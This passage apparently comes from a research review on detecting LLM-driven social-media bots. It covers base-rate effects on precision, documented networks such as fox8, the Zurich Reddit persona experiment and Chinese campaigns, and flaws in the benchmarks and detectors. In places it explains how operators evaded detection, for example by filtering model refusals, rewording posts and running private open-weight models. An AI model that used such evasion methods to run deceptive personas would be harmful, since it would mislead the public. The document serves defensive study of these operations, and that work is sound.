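Now apply it to 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are bots. It catches about 99 of the bots, but it also flags 1.7 percent of the 9,900 humans, or about 169 people. Its precision has dropped from 98.3 to 37 percent. In general, with a base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*,

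precision = *r b* / (*r b* + *f* (1 − *b*))

The next table applies this formula to the same detector and to two real ones, BotMoE and Botometer. For BotMoE, it uses the 91 percent recall and 16 percent false-positive rate estimated earlier from its TwiBot-20 scores. The Botometer rates come from Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test of version 3 on all their accounts, which implies a false-positive rate of about 2.5 percent.

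| Share of accounts that are bots | Example detector | BotMoE | Botometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 39% | 48% |
| 1% | 37% | 5% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

At a 1 percent base rate, a platform that automatically suspended every account the example detector flagged would remove 99 bots and 169 people. For nine out of ten suspensions to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one human in 900, with no loss of recall.

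The same detector is much more useful for choosing which accounts to review. Moderators would have 268 accounts to check instead of 10,000, and more than one in three would be a bot. But review helps only if the moderators can tell bots from people. If they judged the flagged accounts as accurately as the Notre Dame students did, they would suspend about 22 of the 99 bots and about 15 of the 169 people, so about two in five suspensions would still be mistakes.

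Reviewers need evidence that the profile doesn't show, such as login records or links to other suspicious accounts. A platform can also choose a response that is easier to reverse, such as limiting how often a flagged account can post until its owner provides more information.

Base rates also cause a problem when researchers use a detector to estimate how common bots are. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that anyone who counts the accounts above a cut-off has already made an assumption about the share of bots they are trying to measure. Botometer's ordinary score implicitly assumes that about half of accounts are bots, and a second score assumes 15 percent.

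### Who gets flagged by mistake

An average false-positive rate can hide large differences between groups. In tests in May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil found that Botometer misclassified as bots 10.5 percent of NASA-related accounts, 12 percent of Nobel laureates, 17.7 percent of Reuters journalists and 21.9 percent of staff at UN Women. The highest figure was 35.9 percent, for staff at the German news agency dpa.

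These groups differ in many ways, so the figures don't show why some were misclassified more often. For instance, Botometer misclassified 14 percent of female directors, but there is no figure for male directors. Language is a likely factor in the dpa result, since Botometer also did worse with German politicians than with American ones. Low activity may be another, because most of the politicians Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found wrongly flagged were largely inactive.

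Labels create a further risk of false alarms for people with strong political views. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that annotators are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. The training data for Botometer's version 4 includes 505 very active political accounts that its developers labelled as bots. They chose these accounts for systematically deleting posts or joining "follow trains", in which users follow one another to gain followers quickly. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, human activists use follow trains too, so a detector trained on these labels may mistake enthusiastic campaigners for bots.

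Katyal cites a 2025 analysis by Himelein-Wachowiak and colleagues that examines the ethics of bot detection with fairness between groups in mind but does not test what happens when operators rewrite their bots' text.

Measuring false positives is easier than measuring recall because it requires only accounts whose owners are known to be human. A platform could recruit verified volunteers who post in different languages and at different rates, and run its detector on their accounts before using it on anyone else. This test would avoid the label problem because nobody would have to recognise a bot.

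## LLM-driven accounts found on live platforms

The first well-documented botnet to use a modern language model was fox8, the Twitter network whose accounts posted ChatGPT's refusals.

### How fox8 came to light

Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. The search covered October 2022 to April 2023 and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100 of these accounts, 76 seemed to belong to people quoting ChatGPT, and the other 24 looked like bots.

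Some of the bot-like accounts kept linking to the same three websites, whose domains were all registered within two days in February 2023. The sites shared an IP address, took their articles from outlets such as Forbes and Vox, and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. The fox8 botnet consists of the 1,140 accounts in the search results that had linked to at least one of these sites.

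If 24 percent of the 9,112 accounts were bots, the search for the phrase found about 2,200 bots, or between 1,500 and 3,000 allowing for the small sample. Fox8 therefore made up perhaps half of them. Yang and Menczer did not investigate the rest, which lacked the shared links.

Each fox8 account followed about 13 others in the group. Fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as were the other accounts that had posted the phrase. On average, they had 74 followers and followed 140 accounts, so they also had many contacts outside the group. Many posted selfies stolen from other sites. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and only about 3 percent of their tweets linked to the three websites.

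On average, 26 percent of a bot's posts were original tweets, 36 percent were replies and 38 percent were reposts. That even mix looks more human than the repetitive histories of the older botnets. But the mix was similar from bot to bot, while it varied widely among the human accounts in the comparison, so Yang and Menczer suspected that the bots all followed a single rule.

The shares were only loosely bunched, though, with standard deviations of 21 or 22 percentage points. If every account had followed one fixed rule and had 100 posts, the standard deviation would have been about five points. A single rule fits the data only if many accounts had posted very little, or perhaps if some still had posts from earlier owners.

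The accounts' recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed the use of a language model, about one per account. In 81 percent of these, ChatGPT was refusing to write something harmful. Another 12 percent came from requests it couldn't carry out, such as looking up a tweet. Harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so these figures are weak evidence of what the operator usually asked for.

### Detectors tested on fox8

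Yang and Menczer combined the 1,140 bots with 1,140 human accounts from four older datasets to create fox8-23, which they used to test existing tools. Newer detectors have since been trained on the dataset.

Botometer scored accounts from 0 to 5. At a cut-off of 2.5, its recall was close to zero for the overall score and for each specialised classifier.

GPTZero, a commercial machine-text detector, did no better. It needs at least 250 characters, so Yang and Menczer joined each account's tweets into one document. GPTZero gave both these documents and individual sentences almost no chance of being machine-written, even the sentences in the refusals, which certainly came from a model.

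OpenAI's own text classifier also failed on the joined tweets. When it scored tweets one at a time, the refusals got very high scores, but the bots' other tweets scored anywhere in the range. Yang and Menczer therefore averaged the scores of each account's tweets. The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and the humans 48.6. The best cut-off, 52.7, gave an F1 of 0.84. They chose that cut-off on the same accounts they tested it on, which slightly inflates the F1.

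Despite the F1 of 0.84, the rate of false alarms was very high. The bots' averages had a standard deviation of 2.6 and the humans' 9.7. If both sets of scores were roughly bell-shaped, the cut-off was 1.9 standard deviations below the bots' mean and 0.4 above the humans', which implies a recall of about 97 percent and a false-positive rate of about 34 percent. These rates give an F1 of 0.84 when half the accounts are bots. If one account in a hundred were a bot, only about 3 percent of the flagged accounts would be bots.

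The classifier did about as badly on live accounts as those rates predict. Yang and Menczer drew accounts from a random sample of tweets posted during one week of May 2023. The classifier flagged 815, or 41 percent, of the 1,986 accounts that had at least one English tweet that wasn't a repost. Yang and Menczer inspected the profiles, timelines and contacts of the 250 accounts with the highest scores and looked for signs of coordination. Only a few seemed suspicious, and even for those they could not be sure that a model had written the tweets. Many of the others had just one or two very short tweets.

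The highest scorers may have been the wrong accounts to check. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the 250th account on the list scored about 60 or more, but roughly four in five fox8 accounts scored below 60. Any bots like fox8's in the sample would mostly have been among the 565 flagged accounts that nobody inspected.

Yang and Menczer thought that a method for detecting coordination would find the network through the accounts' shared links, hashtags and contacts, but they did not run one.

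### Networks on X that leaked their prompts

An operator can stop posting refusals by filtering for a few phrases or by switching to a model that seldom refuses. One operator on X tried a less restricted model, but its accounts leaked other text instead of refusals. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes the operator's network of at least 686 accounts, which had posted more than 130,000 times since January 2024. The accounts had conservative personas and mostly supported Donald Trump and other Republican candidates. They also replied to posts about sport, probably as camouflage.

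In May 2024 one of these accounts replied to a senator with a message identifying itself as a language model trained by OpenAI. In June the operator switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse as little as possible. Dolphin often added notes about its instructions, and the software posted those too. One note said that the tweet did not mention Israel, as instructed. Others referred to saving kittens, which matched a prompt published by Dolphin's creator that threatens to kill a kitten whenever the model disobeys.

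Linvill and Warren learned from the leaks which models the operator used, but they don't explain how they first noticed the network. X seems to have missed it, since they found no sign in archived data that any of the network's accounts had been suspended.

Unlike fox8, this network had several of the traits that older detectors look for. The accounts were new and had about 24 followers on average, most of them apparently fake. They only replied to other people's posts and never answered anyone who replied to them. Digital DNA would encode each account as an unbroken string of Cs. Linvill and Warren did not test a bot detector on the accounts, so it is unknown whether one would have flagged them.

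Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes another network, in which at least 400 X accounts promoted people and policies of the second Trump administration. Its operator used a model to reword each message many times, so a search for identical posts would miss most of the network's posts.

Timing can still reveal such a network. The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* reports on more than 1,360 fake accounts that Alethea and the Clemson University group of Linvill and Warren first detected. A quarter of the accounts' posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute. Almost nobody types that fast, but a person could post at that rate by pasting prepared text.

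### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own opinions, announced that University of Zurich researchers had been running LLM-driven persona accounts there for months. The personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

This operation was more careful than fox8. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) summarises how it worked. For some comments, a model first guessed the other user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The software generated sixteen possible replies to each post, had a model pick the best in a knockout contest, and published the winner after a random delay. The researchers told the moderators that they had reviewed every comment by hand, according to the announcement reproduced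 in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). That review would presumably have caught any refusals.

The researchers started 34 accounts. Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else. The other 13 continued, and Ho puts their output at 10 to 15 posts a day. That must be the total for all 13, because the whole experiment produced only about 1,700 comments in four months. Each account therefore posted about once a day, far too rarely to stand out by its posting rate.

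Forum users didn't catch them either. The researchers' draft paper, quoted by Live Science, reported that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The 13 accounts were still active when the moderators listed them, more than a month after the researchers confessed. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported their suspension two days later.

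It is unclear what Reddit detected in the 21 accounts it banned. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the experiment, according to the technology news site 404 Media. Administrata, which appears to have reposted 404 Media's coverage, attributes the bans to automated spam filters. Such filters may have reacted to new accounts becoming active in a large forum, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote the comments.

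A method that looks for accounts commenting in the same discussions would have found few cases, because the archive that Jaidka and Ahmed studied contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions.

The comments had a recognisable style. Jaidka and Ahmed used a model to label the comments' rhetoric and found that 75 percent cited an outside source such as a law or a study, 65 percent appealed to personal experience and 93 percent contained some disagreement or correction. In earlier studies of the same forum, most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority, a difference that Jaidka and Ahmed call a signature of the accounts.

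It is not yet clear whether a detector could use this signature. The human figures come from other studies, not the same discussions, and nobody has measured how many ordinary users argue this way. The typical comment was also 226 words long, several times the length of a standard post on X.

### What AI companies and platforms can see

If an operator uses a model hosted by an AI company, the company can read the prompts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, whose accounts OpenAI banned. One group wrote prompts in Chinese asking for English comments, in the voices of various Americans, complaining that data centres were raising electricity bills. Accounts on X that were likely fake then posted the comments.

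The same users had ChatGPT edit their internal work reports. The reports described a plan to build believable personas with everyday lives, keep backup accounts ready and separate the accounts' activity so platforms wouldn't notice the coordination. The users also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms. Outside researchers couldn't have seen any of this. OpenAI doesn't disclose what first drew its attention to the users.

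These were teams of people who used a model to write, edit and code, which resembles the lower levels of automation that Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe. Most of the posts that OpenAI traced got little or no response.

In August 2026 X announced that it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, about 200 of which posted about AI data centres, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). The operation probably overlapped with the one OpenAI had exposed, since TechSpot noted that at least two of X's example images had appeared in OpenAI's report. X named no accounts or operators (The Next Web, *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*), so outsiders can't test a detector on the accounts or check how many used a language model.

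Platforms have their own technical evidence, including internet addresses, login patterns, device details and connections between accounts (Renée DiResta, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*). Until a few years ago, Twitter and other companies often gave researchers the data on networks they had removed. DiResta's former group at Stanford published more than 70 analyses of such networks and related operations between 2019 and 2024. The companies have largely stopped sharing this data, so the accounts they catch with private evidence seldom reach academic benchmarks.

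An AI company sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before, so a ban by one company had not stopped that actor from using another's model. An operator can avoid this scrutiny altogether by downloading an open-weight model and running it privately.

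In September 2026 the New York Times reported that groups in China and Iran and two private Israeli firms had used Chinese open-weight models to run thousands of fake accounts. According to *NYT*, The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, US officials described software agents that handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. These agents did much more than ChatGPT did for the fox8 botnet. US intelligence agencies and security experts traced the campaigns, but the summary doesn't include their methods.

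One of the Israeli firms, IntelEye, confirmed part of the story. Its co-founder said it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The firm says this was defensive research and denies running influence campaigns. If platforms blocked the other 9,000, their defences worked fairly well, but the accounts may have failed for other reasons.

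### Why known cases can't give a miss rate

The next table shows what exposed the main cases, and whether a more careful operator could have avoided it.

| Accounts | What exposed them | Could the operator have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| fox8 | Posted refusals, then shared links | Yes, with a phrase filter and more varied links |
| Clemson's 686 accounts | First clue unpublished; leaked prompts revealed the models | The leaks, yes |
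| Zurich, 21 accounts | Reddit's bans | Unknown |
| Zurich, 13 accounts | The researchers' own disclosure | Yes, by keeping quiet |
| Chinese data-centre campaign | Prompts and files given to ChatGPT | Yes, with a private model |
| Agents on open-weight models | Intelligence and security investigators | Unknown |

No academic bot detector appears in the middle column, though there may be exceptions elsewhere. The Odessa Journal reports a machine-learning study that detected fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X between 2024 and 2026 with a recall of 83 percent. But the report is third-hand and gives no indication of how many of the accounts used a language model. The classifiers were also trained on human labels, so the recall figure may not count fake accounts that the annotators mistook for real people.

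The bigger problem is that most of these cases became known through something the operator did wrong or chose to reveal. Suppose 100 operators run networks of the same size, and investigators catch only the ten who forget to filter their output. Every published case would then come from an operator who didn't filter. Researchers could measure a detector's recall on those ten networks, but they would learn nothing directly about the others and wouldn't know how many there were. Yang and Menczer made the same point about fox8, which they called "likely the tip of the iceberg".

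Lists made by users have a similar gap. In *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026) studied 3,389 accounts that Reddit users had identified as bots through at least ten "good bot" or "bad bot" replies. They think they undercounted covert bots, which may delete their accounts before receiving ten such replies. Most of the bots in their data are long-lived and helpful.

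Selecting accounts by the refusals they posted probably makes detectors look better than they are, because an operator who doesn't filter out a model's refusals may also be careless about timing and followers. This makes Botometer's near-zero recall on fox8 more worrying.

The Zurich experiment is unusual because the total number of accounts is known. Reddit banned 21 of the 34, or 62 percent, and missed the rest until the researchers came forward. This gives a measured miss rate, but only for one operator, one forum and one company's private filters. The false-positive rate is unknown because Reddit hasn't published how many ordinary new users the same filters banned.

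## Detectors retrained on LLM-driven bots

Botometer's developers had trained it on older bots, so its near-zero recall on fox8 is weak evidence of what a detector could learn from LLM-driven accounts. Several groups have since trained detectors on such accounts, and the best classify about 98 percent of accounts correctly. Most of this evidence comes from two public datasets, fox8-23 and BotSim-24, and bots are probably easier to identify in both than on a real platform.

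### fox8-23 and BotSim-24

The fox8-23 dataset pairs the fox8 bots with 1,140 human accounts. Yang and Menczer picked these accounts at random from four older, hand-labelled datasets, 285 from each. The human accounts' tweets date from years before ChatGPT, so the humans and the bots posted in different years.

In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the bots in the BotSim-24 dataset themselves. For the human accounts, they collected a year of posts and comments, ending in June 2024, from six Reddit news forums. Five Reddit users checked each account, and the researchers kept only the 1,907 accounts that all five judged human.

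They then added 1,000 bots that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The bots' task was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics. About 30 percent of each bot's output served that goal, and the rest was about other news.

The model generated a name for each bot and a short description of it. It then planned how often the bot would post and comment, and in how many forums, using statistics from the human accounts. For each planned action, the program sent the model recent posts from the forum, the bot's own earlier posts and comments, and a news story that the model had rewritten to make it false. The model chose what to reply to and imitated the sentence pattern of a sample comment.

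The bots replied to recorded comments, and none of their replies appeared on Reddit, so the commenters could not respond.

### Why graph detectors did well on BotSim-24

Qiao and colleagues trained 11 existing detectors on BotSim-24, including these five:

| Detector | Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural network | Text | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa with account statistics | Text, statistics | 67.6% |
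| AdaBoost | Statistics, such as the number of posts | 77.5% |
| RGT | Text, statistics, ties | 82.3% |
| BotRGCN | Text, statistics, ties | 89.9% |

The text-only detector was less accurate than a program that called every account human, which would be right 66 percent of the time. Prompting a language model to judge the text did not work much better. GPT-4 Turbo was right 39 percent of the time without examples and 71 percent with five.

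Qiao and colleagues found that a gap in their simulation explains much of why an account's ties appeared to be the best evidence for detecting LLM-driven bots. Ties in the dataset record who replied to whom, and no human in it ever replies to a bot, so any account that has received a reply from a human must be human. This rule would fail on a real platform, where people reply to convincing personas. In a sample that Qiao and colleagues took from TwiBot-20, 15 percent of the ties ran from a human to a bot.

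To test their explanation, they randomly reversed the direction of some ties, which created replies from humans to bots. The graph detectors' scores fell at first but rose again once more than about half of the ties were reversed, presumably because the reversed ties formed a new pattern that the detectors could learn.

An account's choice of forums may be another shortcut for detectors. People wrote only 10 of the 488 comments in GlobalTalk, the smallest of the six forums, so an account that commented there was almost certainly a bot.

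### How TRACE-Bot works

The detector with the highest accuracy on both datasets is *TRACE-Bot*, published in April 2026. It classifies an account in five steps:

1. The program joins the text in the account's profile, such as the name, bio and location, and passes it through GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 produces a vector for each word or part of a word, and the program averages them.
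2. It measures how repetitive the account's sequence of actions is by compressing it, as described earlier.
3. Two machine-text detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, score each tweet. Both measure how predictable the wording is to a language model, since models tend to choose words that they rate as likely. The program keeps the average, spread, highest and lowest scores, and the share of tweets above a cut-off.
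4. A small neural network turns the results of steps 2 and 3, along with numbers from the profile such as the follower count, into a second vector.
5. A final classifier takes both vectors and outputs the probability that the account is a bot.

The researchers trained the detector separately on each dataset, using 60 percent of the accounts for training, 20 percent to decide when to stop training, and 20 percent for testing.

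### Scores on the two datasets

They also retrained 11 older detectors, one of them in three variants. A selection of the results:

| Detector | fox8-23 accuracy | BotSim-24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA with compression | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| LMBot | 89.7% | 48.5% |
| BotMoE | 93.2% | 66.3% |
| SEBot | 93.4% | 60.0% |
| BotRGCN, weakest variant | 67.5% | 56.8% |
| BotRGCN, best variant on each dataset | 97.4% | 69.2% |
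| BotDGT | 55.8% | 84.2% |
| CACL | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| TRACE-Bot | 98.5% | 97.5% |

On fox8-23, six of the 13 retrained detectors were more than 90 percent accurate. On BotSim-24, only CACL, a 2024 graph method that uses the communities accounts belong to, exceeded 90 percent, and Digital DNA did little better than chance, probably because the bots' activity plans copied human statistics.

TRACE-Bot's lead over CACL is tiny. The published scores imply that TRACE-Bot made seven errors on the 456 accounts in the fox8-23 test, missing three bots and wrongly flagging four humans, while CACL made nine. On BotSim-24, TRACE-Bot made ten errors and CACL about twelve. In another experiment on BotSim-24 with the same data split, TRACE-Bot scored 98.75 percent, or five errors, so its error count changed more between runs than it differed from CACL's.

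The low scores for some older detectors may be due more to how the researchers ran them than to the detectors themselves. BotRGCN scored between 57 and 69 percent on BotSim-24 here, but 89.9 percent in Qiao and colleagues' test. The different proportions of bots in the two tests can't explain the gap. If Qiao and colleagues' F1 refers to the bots, their figures imply that BotRGCN caught about 96 percent of bots and wrongly flagged 13 percent of humans, which would make it about 91 percent accurate on a test with equal numbers of bots and humans.

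The TRACE-Bot paper says its BotSim-24 test set kept the dataset's original proportions, but the scores show otherwise. BotRuler, a rule-based detector, flagged 99.9 percent of the bots and was right exactly half the time. When a detector flags nearly every account, the share it gets right matches the share that are bots, so half of the test accounts must have been bots. TRACE-Bot's own scores fit a test of 200 bots and 200 humans.

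More seriously, the paper lists BotSim-24 as having 1,000 humans and 1,906 bots, almost exactly the reverse of the true numbers. This is probably more than a misprint, because the researchers also removed accounts labeled as bots from the training data until there were as many bots as humans. They may have swapped the labels throughout.

Swapped labels would not change any accuracy figure, but they would reverse the two kinds of error. As published, TRACE-Bot missed one bot in 200 and wrongly flagged nine humans in 200. Correcting the labels would make that nine missed bots and one flagged human, lowering the false-positive rate from 4.5 percent to 0.5 percent. The paper also reports that one BotRGCN variant found under 10 percent of the bots, but that variant may instead have recognised under 10 percent of the humans.

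The fox8-23 results, the source of the error rates in the earlier base-rate example, don't have this problem. Their false-positive rate of 1.7 percent also depends heavily on the training data. When the researchers trained TRACE-Bot on three fox8 bots for every human, its precision on fox8-23 fell to 83 percent. If the test set was still balanced, the detector flagged about one human in five as a bot.

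### Profiles alone are enough

The researchers also trained versions of TRACE-Bot with only some of its information:

| Information used | fox8-23 accuracy | BotSim-24 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Order of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Machine-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Order of actions and machine-text scores | 92.8% | 78.3% |

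On BotSim-24, the profile-only version made four errors and the full model made ten. The difference is too small to show that the extra information hurts accuracy, but there is no sign that it helps. This means the detector can work without anything the bots posted, which is surprising because a language model wrote and ran them.

Something in the BotSim-24 profiles, probably the text, must give the bots away. Qiao and colleagues' detectors that used only account statistics reached at most 78 percent, and they had the length of an account's name but not the name itself or the description. The language model invented both for every bot. One example bot in the BotSim paper is called "Emma Nguyen", but Reddit usernames can't contain spaces, and people often choose nicknames. People can also leave the description blank. A detector that learned such differences would have learned how one simulation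 writes names and descriptions.

The fox8 profiles have a different weakness, since most of the bots promoted cryptocurrency and mentioned it in their bios. A version of TRACE-Bot that used only the profile text was 92 percent accurate on fox8-23. One of the paper's examples of a successful detection is an account whose bio included "Web3" and "SBF", the initials of the cryptocurrency executive Sam Bankman-Fried. The bio is presented as a sign that a language model ran the account, but many real cryptocurrency enthusiasts had similar bios in early 2023. The humans in the dataset were very unlikely to mention Bankman-Fried, because researchers collected the data on the human accounts before he became famous.

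The difference in dates creates other possible shortcuts. TRACE-Bot's profile features include the account's creation date, and some fox8 accounts were created in 2023, years after the human data were collected. The features also include language and time zone settings. If Twitter changed which settings it supplied to researchers between the two collections, a missing value alone could distinguish the bots from the humans.

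Yang and Menczer found the fox8 bots by searching for "as an ai language model", so every bot had posted that phrase at least once. People tweeting years before ChatGPT would have had no reason to use it. A detector with access to the tweets could score almost perfectly by looking for this phrase, unless researchers removed it first. TRACE-Bot uses the words of the tweets only indirectly, but one of its inputs is each account's highest machine-text score, which a single tweeted refusal might determine.

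Graph detectors may have a shortcut too. The fox8 bots followed and replied to one another, while the human accounts were picked at random from four unrelated datasets and would rarely have had any contact with one another. An account with several ties to others in the dataset is therefore probably a bot, which may partly explain why CACL scored 98 percent.

For OpenAI's machine-text detector, at least, old human tweets were a reasonable substitute for new ones. Yang and Menczer used it to compare the older human accounts in fox8-23 with random Twitter accounts from May 2023. Among random accounts with at least four suitable tweets, the average score did not differ significantly from that of the older accounts.

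Without the profile, TRACE-Bot was still 93 percent accurate on fox8-23 and 78 percent accurate on BotSim-24. These figures are probably a better guide to how well bots can be detected from their behaviour and writing, although refusals may have raised the fox8-23 figure. On BotSim-24, where the test was balanced, the detector was wrong about more than one account in five, which is far too often to act on its classifications automatically.

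### LLM-BotGuard and BotDMM

Other detectors separate LLM-driven bots from older bots as well as from humans. Duan, Li and colleagues (2025) built *LLM-BotGuard*, which combines a mixture of experts, as in BotMoE, with a graph neural network and features based on patterns in bots' behaviour and writing. They report that it significantly outperformed existing methods at detecting LLM-driven bots.

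*BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a related detector from several of the same researchers, follows accounts over time. It divides each account's tweets and ties into successive periods and processes the content and the ties separately. It also converts each tweet into a graph of its meaning, which records who did what to whom regardless of the exact wording. The idea is that a language model may structure the same thought slightly differently from a person, even when both sentences look equally natural.

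BotDMM's main test uses simulated LLM-driven accounts rather than accounts that a language model ran on Twitter. The researchers took 3,000 bots from TwiBot-20, replaced their tweets and profile descriptions with text from Chirper.ai, a social network on which language models run all the accounts, and relabelled the bots as LLM-driven. The Chirper.ai text comes from *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023).

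One advantage of this design over fox8-23 is that the altered accounts keep the follower counts and creation dates of ordinary TwiBot-20 bots, so a detector can't easily use those features to separate the LLM-driven bots from the older ones. But all of the LLM-driven bots' text comes from one website, Chirper.ai, in 2023, while the other accounts' text comes from Twitter in 2020 or earlier. A detector could do well by learning how Chirper.ai posts differ from tweets in topic, length or format, without learning anything about language models in general.

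Duan and colleagues also made the accounts' ties partly artificial, rewiring them for each period with a procedure meant to imitate how an LLM-driven bot chooses its connections. Whether a detector's success with these ties would carry over to real operators' bots therefore depends on whether those bots would choose similar connections.

### Training on one botnet and testing on another

All of these high scores come from detectors that were trained on some of a dataset's bots and tested on others. The bots in fox8-23 came from one operator's network, and those in BotSim-24 ran on the same model with the same instructions. Echeverría and colleagues showed with older bots that such scores can mislead. Their classifier's average recall fell to 58 percent on kinds of bot missing from its training data.

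The obvious next test is to train a detector on one LLM-driven botnet and try it on another. Duan and colleagues, who developed TRACE-Bot, had two datasets but did not run this test. They used BotSim-24 as an extra benchmark to check whether their approach worked on Reddit, but they presumably had to retrain the detector, because BotSim-24 lacks the follower counts and verified badges that TRACE-Bot uses on Twitter.

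Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, say that they trained detectors on TwiBot-22 and tested them on several sets of LLM-driven bots, including BotSim-24. But their BotSim-24 scores for all ten detectors are identical to the ones Qiao and colleagues got by training on BotSim-24 itself. The scores can't have come from detectors trained on TwiBot-22, so they don't show how detectors trained on older bots handle new ones.

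The closest comparison is the experimental network that La Gatta and colleagues studied. Its bots were new to the detectors, although they weren't LLM-driven personas. None of the detectors was more than 56 percent accurate.

Moving a detector between fox8-23 and BotSim-24 would be difficult because Twitter and Reddit record different data about an account. The detector could use only what the two datasets share, mainly names, descriptions, post text and the order of actions. Names and descriptions are also the most likely sources of shortcuts, so a detector that relied on them could do well on one dataset and fail on the other.

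A fairer test would use two botnets from the same platform. For example, researchers could train a detector on fox8 and test it on the 686 political accounts that Linvill and Warren found on X. They would need human accounts that discussed the same subjects in the same months as the bots, so that the detector couldn't tell them apart by topic or date. They would also have to delete the refusals and leaked prompts that exposed the two networks.

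Yang and Menczer already had a better comparison group for fox8 than the one in their dataset. Their search found 7,972 other accounts that had posted "as an ai language model" during the same months, most of them seemingly run by people interested in AI. With these accounts as the comparison group, the two groups would no longer differ in dates or in use of the phrase, and would differ less in subject. But the accounts would need checking first, because Yang and Menczer's sample of 100 suggests that roughly one in eight was also a bot.

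Retraining may still be useful after investigators have found part of a network. Trained on only a tenth of the fox8-23 training data (fewer than 200 accounts), TRACE-Bot reached an F1 of 0.90. A platform that had confirmed about a hundred of one operator's bots might therefore find many of the others, even if the detector relied on a shortcut such as the bots' focus on cryptocurrency. The platform would still have to check the flagged accounts, because some would belong to real cryptocurrency enthusiasts.

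## Tests of detection by coordination between accounts

Retraining a detector helps to find the rest of a botnet only after someone has confirmed part of it. Coordination detection needs no confirmed accounts because it compares all the accounts in a sample with one another. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general procedure that covers many of the older methods as special cases:

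1. Choose a kind of trace that independent users would be unlikely to share, such as links, reposts, images, hashtags or posting times.
2. List each account's traces, and drop accounts that have too few to compare.
3. Give rare traces more weight than common ones.
4. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
5. Keep only the strongest ties.
6. Group the accounts that the remaining ties connect, directly or through other accounts.

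Someone then has to inspect the groups, because similarity doesn't show whether the accounts are automated or mean any harm.

### An example with four accounts

A common way to weight a shared link is to divide the number of accounts in the sample by the number that shared the link, then take the logarithm.

| Link | Shared by | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Front-page news story | A, B, C, D | ln(4/4) = 0 |
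| Popular video | B, C, D | ln(4/3) = 0.29 |
| First post on an obscure blog | A, B | ln(4/2) = 0.69 |
| Second post on the same blog | A, B | ln(4/2) = 0.69 |
| Recipe | C | ln(4/1) = 1.39 |
| Football report | D | ln(4/1) = 1.39 |

The news story counts for nothing because everyone shared it. The similarity of two accounts is then

(sum of squared weights of the links both shared) / (length of one account × length of the other)

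where an account's length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights of all its links. This measure, called cosine similarity, runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. A and B have the two blog posts in common, which gives 0.69² + 0.69² = 0.96. Their lengths are 0.98 and 1.02, so their similarity is also 0.96.

| Pair | Similarity with weights | Similarity if all links count equally |
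|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| A and C, or A and D | 0 | 0.33 |
| B and C, or B and D | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| C and D | 0.04 | 0.67 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, only the tie between A and B remains, so they form the only suspicious group. If all links counted equally, the same cut-off would put all four accounts in one group, even though C and D have only a news story and a popular video in common.

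The calculation does not use the accounts' age, followers or writing style. The result would be the same if A and B each had a convincing profile and years of history, or if a language model reworded every post around the links.

### Results on influence campaigns

Pacheco and colleagues tried the procedure on five sets of Twitter data, with a different trace each time.

| Trace | Setting | Accounts found |
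|---|---|---|
| Account names that passed from one account to another | Botometer's query logs | 7,879 that had shared names |
| Near-identical images | Hong Kong protests | 315, in one group for the protests and two against |
| The same hashtags in the same order on one day | 2018 US midterm elections | 1,809 |
| The same reposts | Syria's White Helmets, a volunteer organisation | Separate groups for and against the organisation |
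| Posts in the same half-hour periods | Promotion of 25 cryptocurrencies | Groups that appeared to inflate prices, along with other spam |

One group of six accounts in the Botometer logs passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts posed as fundraisers for both political camps, apparently to collect donations from both. Someone who looked at one of these accounts on a single day would have seen an ordinary partisan.

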